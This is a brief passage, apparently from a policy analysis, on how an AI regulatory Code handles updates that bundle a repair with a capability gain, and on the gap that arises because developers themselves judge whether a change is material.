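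Some conflict remains when one update contains both a repair and a large gain in capability, because the developer might want to release it immediately to deliver the repair, while the Code would require a new assessment first. The developer can usually avoid the delay by releasing the repair separately. The bigger drawback of the compromise is that developers are the first to judge whether a change is material, and a regulator will seldom hear about the updates they judge immaterial.
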